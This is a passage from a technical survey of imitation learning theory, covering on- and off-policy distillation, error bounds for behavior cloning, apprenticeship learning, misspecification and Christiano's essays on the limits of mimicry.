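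Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found little advantage in training on student-written answers, even with a student much smaller than its teacher. They taught a model with one billion parameters from teachers with eight billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, and varied who wrote the answers while keeping the rest of the training the same. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written answers and 73% with teacher-written ones. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, gave 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Student-written answers did help on harder versions of Countdown, but this advantage didn't reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

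In this experiment, the student received the teacher's probabilities for every possible token even when the teacher wrote the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the tokens in the recording. Some of the gain that developers attribute to on-policy training may therefore come from the extra information in the teacher's probabilities.

### Experts that make random errors

A teacher can also be better than its recordings. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, which measures regret against the uncorrupted expert, a random error replaces the expert's action at each step with probability η. The number of recordings that cloning needs then grows in proportion to

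(1 / (1 − η))^(H + 2),

and no other method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. With η = 1%, the factor is 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000 steps. With η = 20%, it is already about 8 billion for 100 steps. Few long recordings are free of errors, and after an error the rest of the recording may show situations that the clean expert would never get into.

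When the learner acts and the expert only answers, a wrong answer doesn't change what happens next. If the learner knows how the errors arise, the number of interactive episodes needed grows as H²/(1 − η)², where H is the number of steps and η is the expert's error rate. This expression is about 16,000 for 100 steps and a 20% error rate. The number of episodes also depends more heavily on the accuracy required than it does with recordings. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, recordings have the better bound.

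Interaction alone wasn't enough in the experiments. One task was to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean teacher, behavior cloning learned fastest. When each token had a 20% chance of being wrong, and every token after the first error was random, both cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from over a million interactions. A variant called NAIL, in which the student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling from its probabilities as in standard distillation, reached perfect accuracy.

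### Several teachers

With more than one teacher, the two methods can also aim at different comparators. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a student trained to stay close to all its teachers on average. Under forward KL, which the paper pairs with recorded answers, the ideal student takes the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities. Under reverse KL, which it pairs with on-policy distillation, the ideal student takes their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1.

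Suppose a question has two possible answers. One teacher assigns the right answer a probability of 90%, and two uninformed teachers assign it 50%. A student trained on all three assigns it 63% with forward KL and 68% with reverse KL, so reverse KL preserves more of the informed teacher's knowledge. But if the only other teacher assigns the right answer 0.01%, the student still assigns it 45% with forward KL, but only 3% with reverse KL. Di and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why on-policy distillation often preserves earlier abilities but can fail badly. The original student can count as one of the teachers in their analysis, so the difference can arise even with a single outside teacher.

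A model can also be its own teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which a copy of the student is given extra information, such as a worked solution or feedback on the attempt, and uses it to score the student's answer. The student learns to answer without that information. The comparator is the better-informed copy, which the student may be unable to match from the question alone.

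## Must the learner behave like the expert, or only score as well?

A learner can score as well as an expert without behaving like one. For example, two correct proofs of the same theorem may have no lines in common. Whether the difference matters depends on the reward, which the learner never sees in imitation learning, so a guarantee has to specify which rewards it covers. The learner has to reproduce the expert's behaviour if the guarantee covers every possible reward, but has more freedom if it covers fewer, and can sometimes beat the expert.

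### Every possible reward

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use an identity that makes this precise. It concerns rewards that add up to between 0 and 1 over an episode:

largest regret to the expert over all such rewards = total variation distance between the expert's episodes and the learner's.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose an expert answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, while the learner gives A 30%, B 30% and C 40%. Their probabilities for the event "the answer is A" differ by 0.2, and no event has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.2.

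The identity takes three steps to derive. As before, p and q are the probabilities of an episode under the expert and the learner.

1. For a given reward, the regret is the sum over all episodes of (p − q) × the episode's total reward.
2. The reward that makes this sum largest pays 1 for every episode with p > q and 0 for every other episode.
3. The regret is then the expert's probability of producing one of the paid episodes minus the learner's. That is the total variation distance, because no other event has a larger difference.

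In the example, this reward pays 1 for A and nothing for B or C. The expert scores 0.5 and the learner 0.3.

The identity requires the state to record the whole episode so far, as in a language model, where the state is the text already written. Otherwise, there may be no reward that singles out the right episodes. Suppose an episode has two steps. The expert always goes left, and the learner goes right 10% of the time at each step. The learner departs from the expert in 19% of episodes, so the distance is 0.19. A reward for going left twice gives a regret of 0.19, but it can be given at the second step only if the state records the first. Without that record, the reward has to score each step separately, and the regret can't exceed 0.10. The distance is still an upper limit on the regret in such tasks.

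A guarantee that holds for every reward is therefore a guarantee that the learner behaves like the expert. Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning with log loss gives such a guarantee when the policy class contains the expert. It brings the learner's distribution of episodes close to the expert's in Hellinger distance, which also limits the total variation distance. With a million policies, 10,000 recordings and 95% confidence, the learner falls short of the expert by at most about 6% of the largest possible total reward, whatever the reward and even if the expert randomises.

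No learner can beat the expert on every reward. In the example, a reward for answer C puts the learner 0.2 ahead, but a reward for every answer except C puts it 0.2 behind. Every reward has such an opposite, and the recordings are the same under both. A learner can be guaranteed to do better than the expert only if it observes rewards or starts with some knowledge of them.

### Rewards built from known features

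Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they can drive competently but couldn't write down a reward for "driving well", because they would have to give exact weights to speed, following distance, distance from the curb and so on. They therefore assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

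The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its average feature totals. If the expert averages 60 for speed and 80 for lane keeping, and the learner averages 58 and 81, their values differ by at most 2 points under any weights. They may still drive differently, for example if the expert keeps an even speed while the learner alternates between fast and slow.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a policy with matching totals:

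1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, measure its totals and return to step 2.

At the end, the learner mixes the policies by picking one at random before each episode, with probabilities that bring the average totals as close as possible to the expert's. The learner must be able to train policies in the environment, but it never observes the true reward, and the weights it finds need not be the true ones.

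For k features, it is enough to have

(2k / α²) × ln(2k / δ)

demonstrations, where α is the permitted loss as a fraction of the largest possible total and δ the probability of failure. With 10 features and 5% for both α and δ, that is about 48,000. The formula contains neither the number of states nor the size of any policy class, so the expert's policy can be as complicated as it likes. However, if the true reward also depends on something outside the features, the learner can lose an amount proportional to that missing part.

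### A game that can end above the expert

Matching feature totals makes the learner almost as good as the expert and also almost as bad. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), remove the second half of this guarantee. They assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never worse. The weights are then positive or zero, and add up to 1. The learner chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst next to the expert. The value of this game is

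v = max over policies of min over weights of [J(learner) − J(expert)].

Take a driving task with two features and only two policies for the learner to mix:

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50 | 60 |
| Fast | 80 | 40 |
| Careful | 40 | 80 |
| Fast in 3 of 8 episodes, careful in 5 | 55 | 65 |

If the learner always drives fast, the opponent puts all the weight on safety and the learner trails by 20 points. If it always drives carefully, the opponent puts all the weight on speed and the learner trails by 10. The mix in the last row leads by 5 points on both features, so it beats the expert by 5 under any weights. Driving fast more often would reduce the lead on safety, and driving carefully more often would reduce the lead on speed, so v is 5.

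Syed and Schapire find such a mix by applying exponential weights to features instead of policies. In each round, the learner trains the best policy for the current weights, and the algorithm then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did worst. In the example, the algorithm moves weight to safety after each fast round, until the careful policy becomes the better choice. Careful rounds then move weight back to speed until the fast policy is better again. Over many rounds, the learner chooses the fast policy about three-eighths of the time.

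The value of the game, v, is never negative if the learner can use every policy the task allows, as Syed and Schapire assume. For any fixed weights, the best of these policies scores at least as well as the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner can still match or beat the expert when it has to choose before the weights are set. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the guarantee is J(learner) ≥ J(expert) + v − ε, for any ε above zero.

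The extra 5 points come from knowing that speed and safety are both good. A designer who is unsure can add "minus speed" and "minus safety" as features. The mix in the table would then trail by 5 on both. Even a learner that could use every policy, including the expert's, could at best match the expert's totals, so v would be zero. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) describes both methods as aiming to do at least as well as the expert for every set of weights in a chosen range. If that range includes the opposite of every reward, no policy can beat the expert across the whole range.

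Syed and Schapire compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's in a simple simulator of a three-lane highway. One expert drove fast, didn't care about collisions, and had 1.1 of them per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced this rate, while Syed and Schapire's had 0.5 per second at the same speed. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this behavior, but Syed and Schapire's learner drove at medium speed without collisions or leaving the road. It did exactly the same without any demonstrations, so its behavior probably came mostly from the features.

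Both methods train a new policy in every round, which can take a lot of practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that the practice needed can grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. If practice can start from states in the expert's recordings, the amount needed in each round grows only polynomially with the horizon. But errors can then compound with the square of the horizon, as in the old bound for behavior cloning.

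### Questions with many correct answers

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a one-step task in which the learner sees a question and gives a complete answer. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and even spacing, but the learner has to produce only one. Each training question comes with one of its correct answers, and nobody marks the learner's own attempts.

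Cloning guarantees assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a class of limited size. For a collection of student solutions, the class would have to describe how those students write. Joshi and colleagues instead allow the demonstrator to follow any policy and assume that the reward belongs to a class of limited size. When answers are either right or wrong, this means that there is a limited number of possible marking schemes.

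If the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a class of K possible rewards is weaker than assuming a class of K possible demonstrators. For each possible demonstrator, one can define an artificial reward that is 1 for the answers that demonstrator might give and 0 for all others. A learner that scores 99% under the artificial reward for the actual demonstrator has a 99% chance of giving an answer the demonstrator might have given. All those answers are optimal, so the learner loses at most 1% under the true reward. Any guarantee for K rewards therefore also applies to K demonstrators.

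The reverse fails because one marking scheme allows a huge number of optimal demonstrators. With ten questions and three correct answers to each, a demonstrator could choose evenly among any non-empty subset of the correct answers to each question. That already gives 7^10 policies, or about 282 million. (If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the artificial schemes accept those too, and the comparison no longer works.)

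### How maximum likelihood can fail

Minimizing log loss selects a policy that makes the recorded answers most probable, which is little help if the class contains every policy that some marking scheme would accept. Suppose one scheme accepts only answer 0 to every question, and a more lenient one accepts both 0 and 1. If the strict scheme is the true one, all the demonstrations show 0. A policy that answers 0 to the recorded questions and 1 to all others is in the class because the lenient scheme accepts it, and it minimizes log loss because it fits the data perfectly. If nearly all test questions are new, the policy's accuracy is close to zero.

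This is a worst case among policies that fit equally well. A neural network trained on thousands of zeros would probably answer 0 to new questions too, but a low log loss on the recordings doesn't guarantee that it will.

Joshi and colleagues prove that learning with a smaller class, with one policy per scheme that chooses evenly among the accepted answers, can fail even with one question and unlimited data. Suppose the true scheme accepts 101 answers, a false one accepts 100, and they have just one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives that answer, so neither of the two policies in the class is the demonstrator's. The false scheme's policy gives it with probability 1/100, and the true scheme's policy with probability 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false scheme, and the learner is right 1% of the time.

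### Voting among marking schemes

The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose doesn't try to model the demonstrator. For right-or-wrong answers and a demonstrator who is always right, it works as follows:

1. Give each of the M marking schemes a weight of 1.
2. For each question, give the answer whose accepting schemes have the largest total weight.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer and discard every scheme that rejects it.
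4. Double the weight of every scheme that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's, and go on to the next question.

In both examples above, the demonstrator's answer has the votes of both schemes from the start, so the learner never makes a mistake.

Whenever the learner is wrong, the true scheme doubles in weight, although the learner generally doesn't know when this happens. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's. The schemes that accept only the demonstrator's answer, which double, therefore weigh no more than those that accept only the learner's, which are removed. The total starts at M, and after m mistakes the true scheme alone weighs 2^m, so m is at most log₂ M. For a million schemes, this allows at most 19 mistakes, however many questions follow. Without the doubling, the learner could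 make almost half a million mistakes in some classes.

A softer version of the update handles rewards between 0 and 1 and imperfect demonstrators. To answer new questions, the learner runs once through n recorded examples and then uses the weights from a random point in that run. If the demonstrator is optimal, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(demonstrator) − J(learner) ≤ (16 ln M + 12 ln(2/δ)) / n.

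With a million candidate rewards, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the learner is at most 2.7 percentage points behind the expert. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. Syed and Schapire's method also works here if each candidate reward counts as a feature, but Joshi and colleagues derive a slower rate for it, on the order of √(ln M / n).

Their own bound is much weaker for imperfect demonstrators. If the demonstrator scores 10 points below the best possible, the bound allows the learner to trail the demonstrator by 20 points after 10,000 examples and by 1.8 after a million. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that a learner that gives one answer cannot, in general, avoid a slower rate when the demonstrator is imperfect. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the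 right one 52% of the time. To score within one point of the demonstrator, the learner has to find out which answer the demonstrator favours, which takes on the order of 10,000 examples.

A learner that may give two answers to each question doesn't have to choose between them. Chakraborty and Ma's bound for this case, with a million rewards and 10,000 examples, is 0.7 points, however poor the demonstrator is. The second answer helps only if someone can pick out the better one, as when a computer can test a program. The comparison also favours the learner, because the demonstrator gets only one attempt.

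The main obstacle is computation, since the vote has to include every candidate reward. A reward model with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 versions, and the bound would guarantee nothing without hundreds of millions of examples. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends the vote to rewards with continuous parameters and shows that, for many such families, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many questions follow. For linear rewards, the limit is proportional to the number of parameters. The vote still requires heavy computation in general, although Dewasurendra gives an efficient version for families with a single parameter. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether voting among rewards could replace ordinary fine-tuning of language models.

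### What each aim can lose

Joshi and colleagues argue that for most questions people ask a language model, only the quality of the answer matters. In their extreme case, every answer earns full reward, so a learner needs no demonstrations to score perfectly. But if there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data is enough to copy a particular demonstrator's choices. Real collections of answers come from many people with different habits, so a learner that tries to match them uses part of its data to learn differences that don't affect the score.

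But a learner that only matches the expert's value keeps only the behavior that the candidate rewards measure. Suppose the driving expert in the table always stops at level crossings, and neither the fast nor the careful policy ever does. If every episode includes a crossing, the total variation distance between the expert's distribution of episodes and the mix's is 1. The mix still beats the expert by 5 points for any weights on speed and safety, but it earns nothing if the true reward is for stopping. A learner that cloned the expert would have learned to stop even if nobody had listed crossings as a feature, though cloning the other expert would also have copied its attempts to hit cars.

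Cloning can also lose some of the expert's behavior. A total variation distance of 0.01 is small enough for most purposes, but it allows the learner to leave out a precaution that the expert takes in 1% of episodes. The guarantee of a small distance also assumes that the policy class contains the expert, which is hard to ensure when the expert is a varied group of people.

The choice therefore depends partly on whether the designer can describe the task's rewards better than the expert's behaviour. For a mathematical proof, a program can check nearly everything that matters, so matching the expert's value makes sense. Driving well is harder to define, as Abbeel and Ng found when they tried. Any list of features they wrote would probably have left out something that recordings of a good driver might still have contained.

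## What happens when the learner cannot represent the expert?

An expert may do things that no policy in the learner's class can do, which theorists call misspecification. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two roads to the same place, a long, safe one and a short, very narrow one with a cliff on either side. The expert takes the short road. No policy in the learner's class can drive it without eventually falling off, though some can drive the long road. The learner would do best to take the long road, but imitating the expert can lead it onto the short one.

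### Why AggreVaTe takes the cliff road

The preceding example shows a limitation of Ross and Bagnell's own algorithm, AggreVaTe, which they designed because DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Suppose a policy drives off a cliff at the first of 100 steps, then follows the expert's advice to go straight for the other 99. Its error rate is 1%. Another policy stays on the road but steers a little differently from the expert at five harmless points. Its error rate is 5%, so DAgger ranks it below the policy that drives off the cliff.

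AggreVaTe instead trains each policy to choose the actions that lead to the most reward if the expert then takes over. Driving off a cliff gets a low total reward because the expert can't undo it. In the limit of many training rounds, the learner's regret to the expert is at most H × ε_class, where H is the number of steps and ε_class is the loss per step that no policy in the learner's class can avoid.

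On the two roads, as in the skiing lesson, the problem is the assumption that the expert takes over. Suppose the expert would score 95 on the cliff road and 80 on the long one. The best policy in the class also scores 80 on the long road, but any policy in the class that takes the cliff road falls and scores 10. At the junction, AggreVaTe records the expert's scores for both roads, so it learns to take the cliff road. The falls that follow don't change this, because AggreVaTe counts each one against the action at the bend where the car left the road. No policy in the class can take that bend, so they all get the same penalty there.

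| Policy | Score | Regret to the expert | Regret to the best policy in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on the cliff road | 95 | 0 | −15 |
| Best policy in the class, on the long road | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| Learned policy, on the cliff road | 10 | 85 | 70 |

This result is consistent with the bound. At the fatal bend, every policy in the class loses 85 points even if the expert takes over, so averaged over 100 steps, ε_class is 0.85 and H × ε_class is 85. The learner's online regret is zero because no policy in the class would do better in the situations that arise on the cliff road.

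A developer could avoid this problem by recording how well the learner itself does after each action, as the older method SEARN does. At the junction, the developer would then record 10 for the cliff road and 80 for the long road. Ross and Bagnell note that this can be impractical in imitation learning. With a real car, collecting the data would mean driving off cliffs.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, also judges a policy by the complete drives it produces. With the right reward, it would choose the long road. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies this approach for experts outside the policy class and calls the usual assumption of realizability impractical. Another option is to let the learner stop when it can no longer follow the expert. In *Learning When to Stop* (2026), the learner's guarantee weakens as the best policy in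 the class becomes more likely to depart from the expert at some point in an episode.

### The approximation ratio

Misspecification leaves an error that more data can't remove, such as ε_N in DAgger's bound. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much larger the learner's error can be than this unavoidable part when the learner has only recordings. They measure error by D², the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's episodes and the learner's. Let ε_mis be the Hellinger distance between the expert and the closest policy in the class. The guarantee then has the form

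D² ≤ C × ε_mis² + a remainder that shrinks with more data.

C is the approximation ratio. If C = 1, a learner with unlimited data is as close to the expert as its class allows.

Suppose ε_mis is 0.05 and the total reward for an episode is at most 1. The closest policy in the class is then at most 0.05 behind the expert, whatever the reward function. With unlimited data, the learner's regret is at most √C × ε_mis, which is 0.05 for C = 1 but 0.5 for C = 100. If the expert is deterministic, the bound is C × ε_mis², which is 0.25 for C = 100. In that case, the closest policy departs from the expert in at most 0.25% of episodes, but the learner may do so in up to 25%.

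### How log loss can choose the wrong policy

When the policy class contains the expert, a condition called realizability, behavior cloning with log loss has a bound that doesn't grow with the horizon H. Rohatgi and colleagues show that without realizability, its approximation ratio can grow in proportion to H.

An expert answers questions with 100 tokens, each either a or b. It answers 99.9% of questions with a row of a's and the rest with a row of b's. The learner's class contains two policies:

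- Policy A always answers the common questions correctly. On the rare ones, it gives each correct token a probability of only 1%.
- Policy B always answers the rare questions correctly. On the common ones, it gets the first token wrong 20% of the time.

Policy A gives a wrong answer to 0.1% of questions and policy B to about 20%. But A's log loss on a rare question is 4.6 per token, or 460 for the whole answer, which averages 0.46 over all questions. B's average is only 0.22, so behavior cloning chooses B, even though B's D² is about 105 times A's. More recordings make that choice more certain.

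Cloning rejects A because the answers are long. If they were ten tokens long, A's average loss would be 0.046 and cloning would choose A. The choice switches at about 48 tokens because A's loss on a rare question keeps growing with the length of the answer, even though an answer can't be worse than completely wrong.

In general, the ratio for log loss is at most on the order of H × ln W, where W is the largest factor by which the expert's probability for an action can exceed that of a policy in the class. In the example, W is 100. The ratio has no upper limit if a nearly perfect policy gives zero probability to an action the expert takes, since a single recording containing that action makes the policy's log loss infinite.

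If the learner needs a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, an unlucky sample can also raise this ratio by a factor of 1/δ, unless the learner has about H times as much data. Rohatgi and colleagues address this by training separate policies on separate parts of the data, then using the rest to choose among them.

A learner can avoid infinite losses when it has access to the expert's probabilities, as a student language model often does. During training, Rohatgi and colleagues mix a tiny share of the expert's probabilities into each policy's. With H = 100 and 10,000 recordings, their formula sets this share at one part in 100 million. On any action, a policy's log loss can then exceed the expert's by at most 18.4, but the ratio still grows with H.

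### Judging the whole answer at once

The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, keeps the approximation ratio constant however long the episodes are. It compares policies in pairs and chooses the one whose worst comparison is least bad. To compare two policies, it takes the ratio of the probabilities they give to each whole recorded episode and converts that ratio to a number between −1 and 1. In the example, a rare question counts 1 against policy A and a common one counts 0.056 against policy B. Common questions are 999 times as frequent, so the comparison strongly favors A.

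Rohatgi and colleagues consider this method nearly optimal in its use of data but impractical. A class of a million policies has about 500 billion pairs. Training a neural network this way would require searching for the best policy and its strongest rival at the same time.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in some tasks a better-designed loss for each token cannot do as well. Their theorem covers any learner that chooses its rule for each step in order, without considering what the expert does later. Even if such a learner knows the expert's probabilities exactly, its approximation ratio is at least on the order of H. The theorem also covers some interactive methods, including forward training.

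The theorem has important limits:

- The class has separate rules for each step, whereas most neural networks use the same parameters throughout.
- The learner must return a policy from the class.
- In the construction, ε_mis² is 2^(−H). For H = 100 this is about 10^(−30), and an error 100 times as large would still be far too small to notice.

The theorem therefore rules out a better general guarantee, but it doesn't show that every such method loses a noticeable amount of reward. The example with policies A and B shows a large drop in reward, but only for training with log loss.

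Methods that look at whole episodes also face an obstacle. Rohatgi and colleagues study simple language models that compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of known features. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio that grows more slowly than every power of H. The proof relies on an assumption from cryptography that it is hard to learn whether an unknown subset of bits contains an odd number of ones when some of the examples have wrong labels. A ratio of √H is not ruled out, and for H = 100 that would be 10 instead of 100. The result also doesn't apply if the learner can see the expert's probabilities.

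For models with a two-token vocabulary, treating K tokens as one block reduces the ratio to the order of H/K, but computing time rises steeply with K.

Even a ratio of 1 is of little use if ε_mis is large, and small differences per token add up over a long text. Suppose the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 from the expert at every token. Over 1,000 tokens, D² is 1.99 out of a maximum of 2. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for training a language model on text from the internet.

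### Mixing policies at every step

When its policy class prevents a learner from guaranteeing low regret, the learner can use a policy outside the class. The example of the left and right policies in Li and Zhang's 2022 paper showed that a "proper" learner, which always plays a policy from its class, can't guarantee low regret. Tossing a coin at every step avoids this problem and gives an average loss of 49.5 points over 100 steps, compared with 99 for either policy in the class.

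Tossing the coin once per episode and keeping the result doesn't help, because the learner still loses 99 points. Li and Zhang found that an earlier paper mixed policies once per episode but mistakenly scored each policy on the situations that both had produced. In the example, this gives a loss of 49.5 instead of 99.

The example also shows how far dynamic regret, with a new comparator for each round, can differ from static regret, with one comparator for all rounds. Suppose the learner alternates between left and right, and count the average points lost per step:

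| Learner | Learner's loss | Static comparator's loss | Dynamic comparator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between rounds | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin at every step | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

The dynamic comparator always chooses the policy that the alternating learner isn't playing, so it incurs no loss. Neither comparator has an advantage against the coin-tossing learner.

To have no dynamic regret, a learner must play a policy that no member of the class can beat in the situations the learner's policy creates. This resembles a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Li and Zhang's hardness result for dynamic regret relies on this connection, because nobody knows an efficient way to find even an approximate equilibrium in a general two-player game.

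A learner can achieve low static regret by mixing policies from the class. In principle, exponential weights can set the mixture's probabilities, but it has to update a weight for every policy in the class. Li and Zhang's faster method trains several policies on the collected data plus some randomly labelled examples, then mixes them. It requires a small set of states such that any two policies in the class differ in at least one of those states. A 2023 paper by Li and Zhang drops this condition and covers any class, provided the learner can sample from a sufficiently varied collection of states.

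The 2022 method needs on the order of μ²H²/e² labels to reduce the data-dependent part of the bound to e points, compared with H⁴/e² for behavior cloning that counts errors. For H = 100, μ = 2 and e = 1, that is 40,000 labels instead of 100 million, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the class and the number of actions.

Mixing doesn't help on the two roads, where low static regret still means taking the cliff road nearly every time.

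### Too little data or the wrong class?

Compounding error can come from having too few demonstrations or from a policy class that doesn't contain the expert. Foster and colleagues found that the horizon made little difference in a walking task where the learner had the same kind of network as the expert. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), Song, Rohatgi and colleagues ran similar experiments with learners that probably couldn't represent their experts. They trained a simulated walker to run and a simulated dog and humanoid to walk. The expert saw the exact state of the simulation, while the learner saw only the last three camera images.

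Song and colleagues varied episode length from 50 to 450 steps. They scaled the total reward to between 0 and 1 and divided the regret by the learner's average error in predicting the expert's actions. With behavior cloning, this ratio grew strongly with episode length. With DAgger it grew less, probably because the expert could recover from mistakes. They conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding error than lack of data.

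This comparison is suggestive, but the two studies differ in other ways. For example, Song and colleagues trained with squared error, which Foster and colleagues had found less reliable than log loss. A more direct test would compare two learners on the same task, one given the camera images and one given the full state.

Song and colleagues also prove that ε_mis can grow with the horizon. Suppose a new state is drawn at random at every step, the expert takes the one action that fits it, and the learner's sensor gives a useless reading 1% of the time. When that happens, the learner has to guess, and if there are many possible states, it will nearly always guess wrong. About 63% of 100-step episodes will therefore contain at least one such error. More data can't prevent these errors, and neither can a longer memory, because earlier readings reveal nothing about the current state.

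If each state follows from the previous one without randomness, earlier readings do help. For a sensor that fails with probability p, Song and colleagues prove that a version of forward training with unlimited data loses at most on the order of

p + 2H × √S × (8p)^(L/2),

where S is the number of states and L the number of recent readings that the policy uses. With p = 1%, H = 100 and S = 100, the second term is 45 for three readings, which is useless when the total reward is at most 1. For ten readings it is 0.007.

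The experiments fit this pattern. Without randomness in the movements, DAgger did best on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning. When Song and colleagues added random noise to the humanoid's movements, more images didn't help DAgger but sometimes helped reinforcement learning, which beat DAgger at the higher noise levels. Reinforcement learning optimizes for the best policy that uses only the images, so it doesn't have to reproduce actions that depend on information the learner lacks.

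Changing the expert also helped. Song and colleagues trained five experts with different amounts of noise and had DAgger imitate each of them at one fixed noise level. Some experts trained with more noise than that produced better learners than the expert trained for that level, apparently because their actions were easier to predict from the images. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. A developer may therefore get a better learner from a comparator that the learner can match than from the highest-scoring one.

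### When the closest imitation is to fail

*Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, considers an AI system that predicts what its user would do and does the same. Such a system is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It wouldn't plan to take over the world, for instance, unless its user would. But machines and people have different abilities, so most systems won't be able to copy a human exactly. Christiano argues that it is then unclear what imitation means.

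Christiano gives the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the human does. According to Christiano, many natural definitions of the best imitation would have the robot fail every time.

The measures used for imitation guarantees bear this out:

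| Robot's policy | Success rate | Chance of doing the same as the human | D² from the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 5% | 1.55 |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 95% | 0.25% | 1.90 |
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

The distance treats slow stacking as completely different from anything the human does, so only the failures reduce it. Reverse KL, the usual signal in on-policy distillation, gives the same ranking. It is 3.0 for a policy that always fails and infinite for any policy that sometimes stacks slowly. Total variation distance is 0.95 for both of the first two policies, so minimizing it does not favor the one that succeeds.

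The robot that always fails has an approximation ratio of 1, because it is the closest policy in its class. Its regret relative to the human is 95 percentage points of success, while the robot that always stacks slowly has a regret of −5 points. This breaks no guarantee, because the bound of √C × ε_mis is 1.25 here and regret cannot exceed 1.

Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that the system "won't do anything I wouldn't do". The system's behaviour depends on how it approximates a goal it can't reach. He adds that people wouldn't want such a guarantee, since the right behaviour for the robot is something the human never does. In his view, the most obvious response is to go back to maximizing either the outcome, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or a person's rating of each action. A reward for stacked blocks would make the robot stack them slowly. But he thinks it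 is worth trying to repair imitation, because he wants to avoid the problems that maximization can bring.

Arbital's follow-up essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway* looks for a method that combines the advantages of two approaches, one suited to systems too weak to fool their user and the other to systems powerful enough to imitate a human successfully. Practical systems are likely to be very capable in some respects and worse than humans in others. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the human can adapt the demonstration to what the learner can match, for example by stacking the blocks more slowly for the robot. The demonstrator must then know what the robot can't do, which is easy to see with blocks but may be much harder in a complicated task.

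## Can a guarantee promise more than the expert achieves?

A guarantee can promise more than the expert achieves, but only if the learner has information beyond the demonstrations, since the same demonstrations fit both a reward and its opposite. Syed and Schapire's method, for example, uses knowledge of which features are good. Most other methods let the learner observe rewards, and some rely instead on an assumption about experts' mistakes.

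### The learner's own alternatives

Suppose a company has a rule-based program that lays out its web pages. A learner that is guaranteed to do almost as well is useless, because the company can simply keep the program. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, therefore add a second comparator to the existing program, which they call the reference policy. Their algorithm, LOLS, needs a score for each finished result:

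1. The learner's current policy plays up to some step.
2. The algorithm tries every action available there.
3. After each action, the reference finishes the episode with probability β. Otherwise the learner's current policy finishes it.
4. The algorithm records the scores, repeats this for every step and trains the next policy to prefer the actions that scored best.
5. At the end, it picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random.

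With β = 1, LOLS is almost identical to AggreVaTe, which took the cliff road because it valued that road as if the expert would take over. With β = 0.5, LOLS averages the expert's 95 points on the cliff road with the learner's 10 and gets 52.5. Once the learner has mastered the long road, it is worth 80 whether the expert or the learner drives, so LOLS takes it. LOLS would take the cliff road only if β were above 0.82. Like SEARN, however, LOLS has to let the learner fall off the cliff before it can learn to avoid that road.

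Written in terms of reward, the guarantee is

β × [J(reference) − J(learner)] + (1 − β) × D ≤ H × δ.

D adds up, over all steps, how much the learner would gain if another policy in the class chose the action at that step only. If no such one-step deviation helps, D is zero and the learner is "locally optimal". δ is an average error per step.

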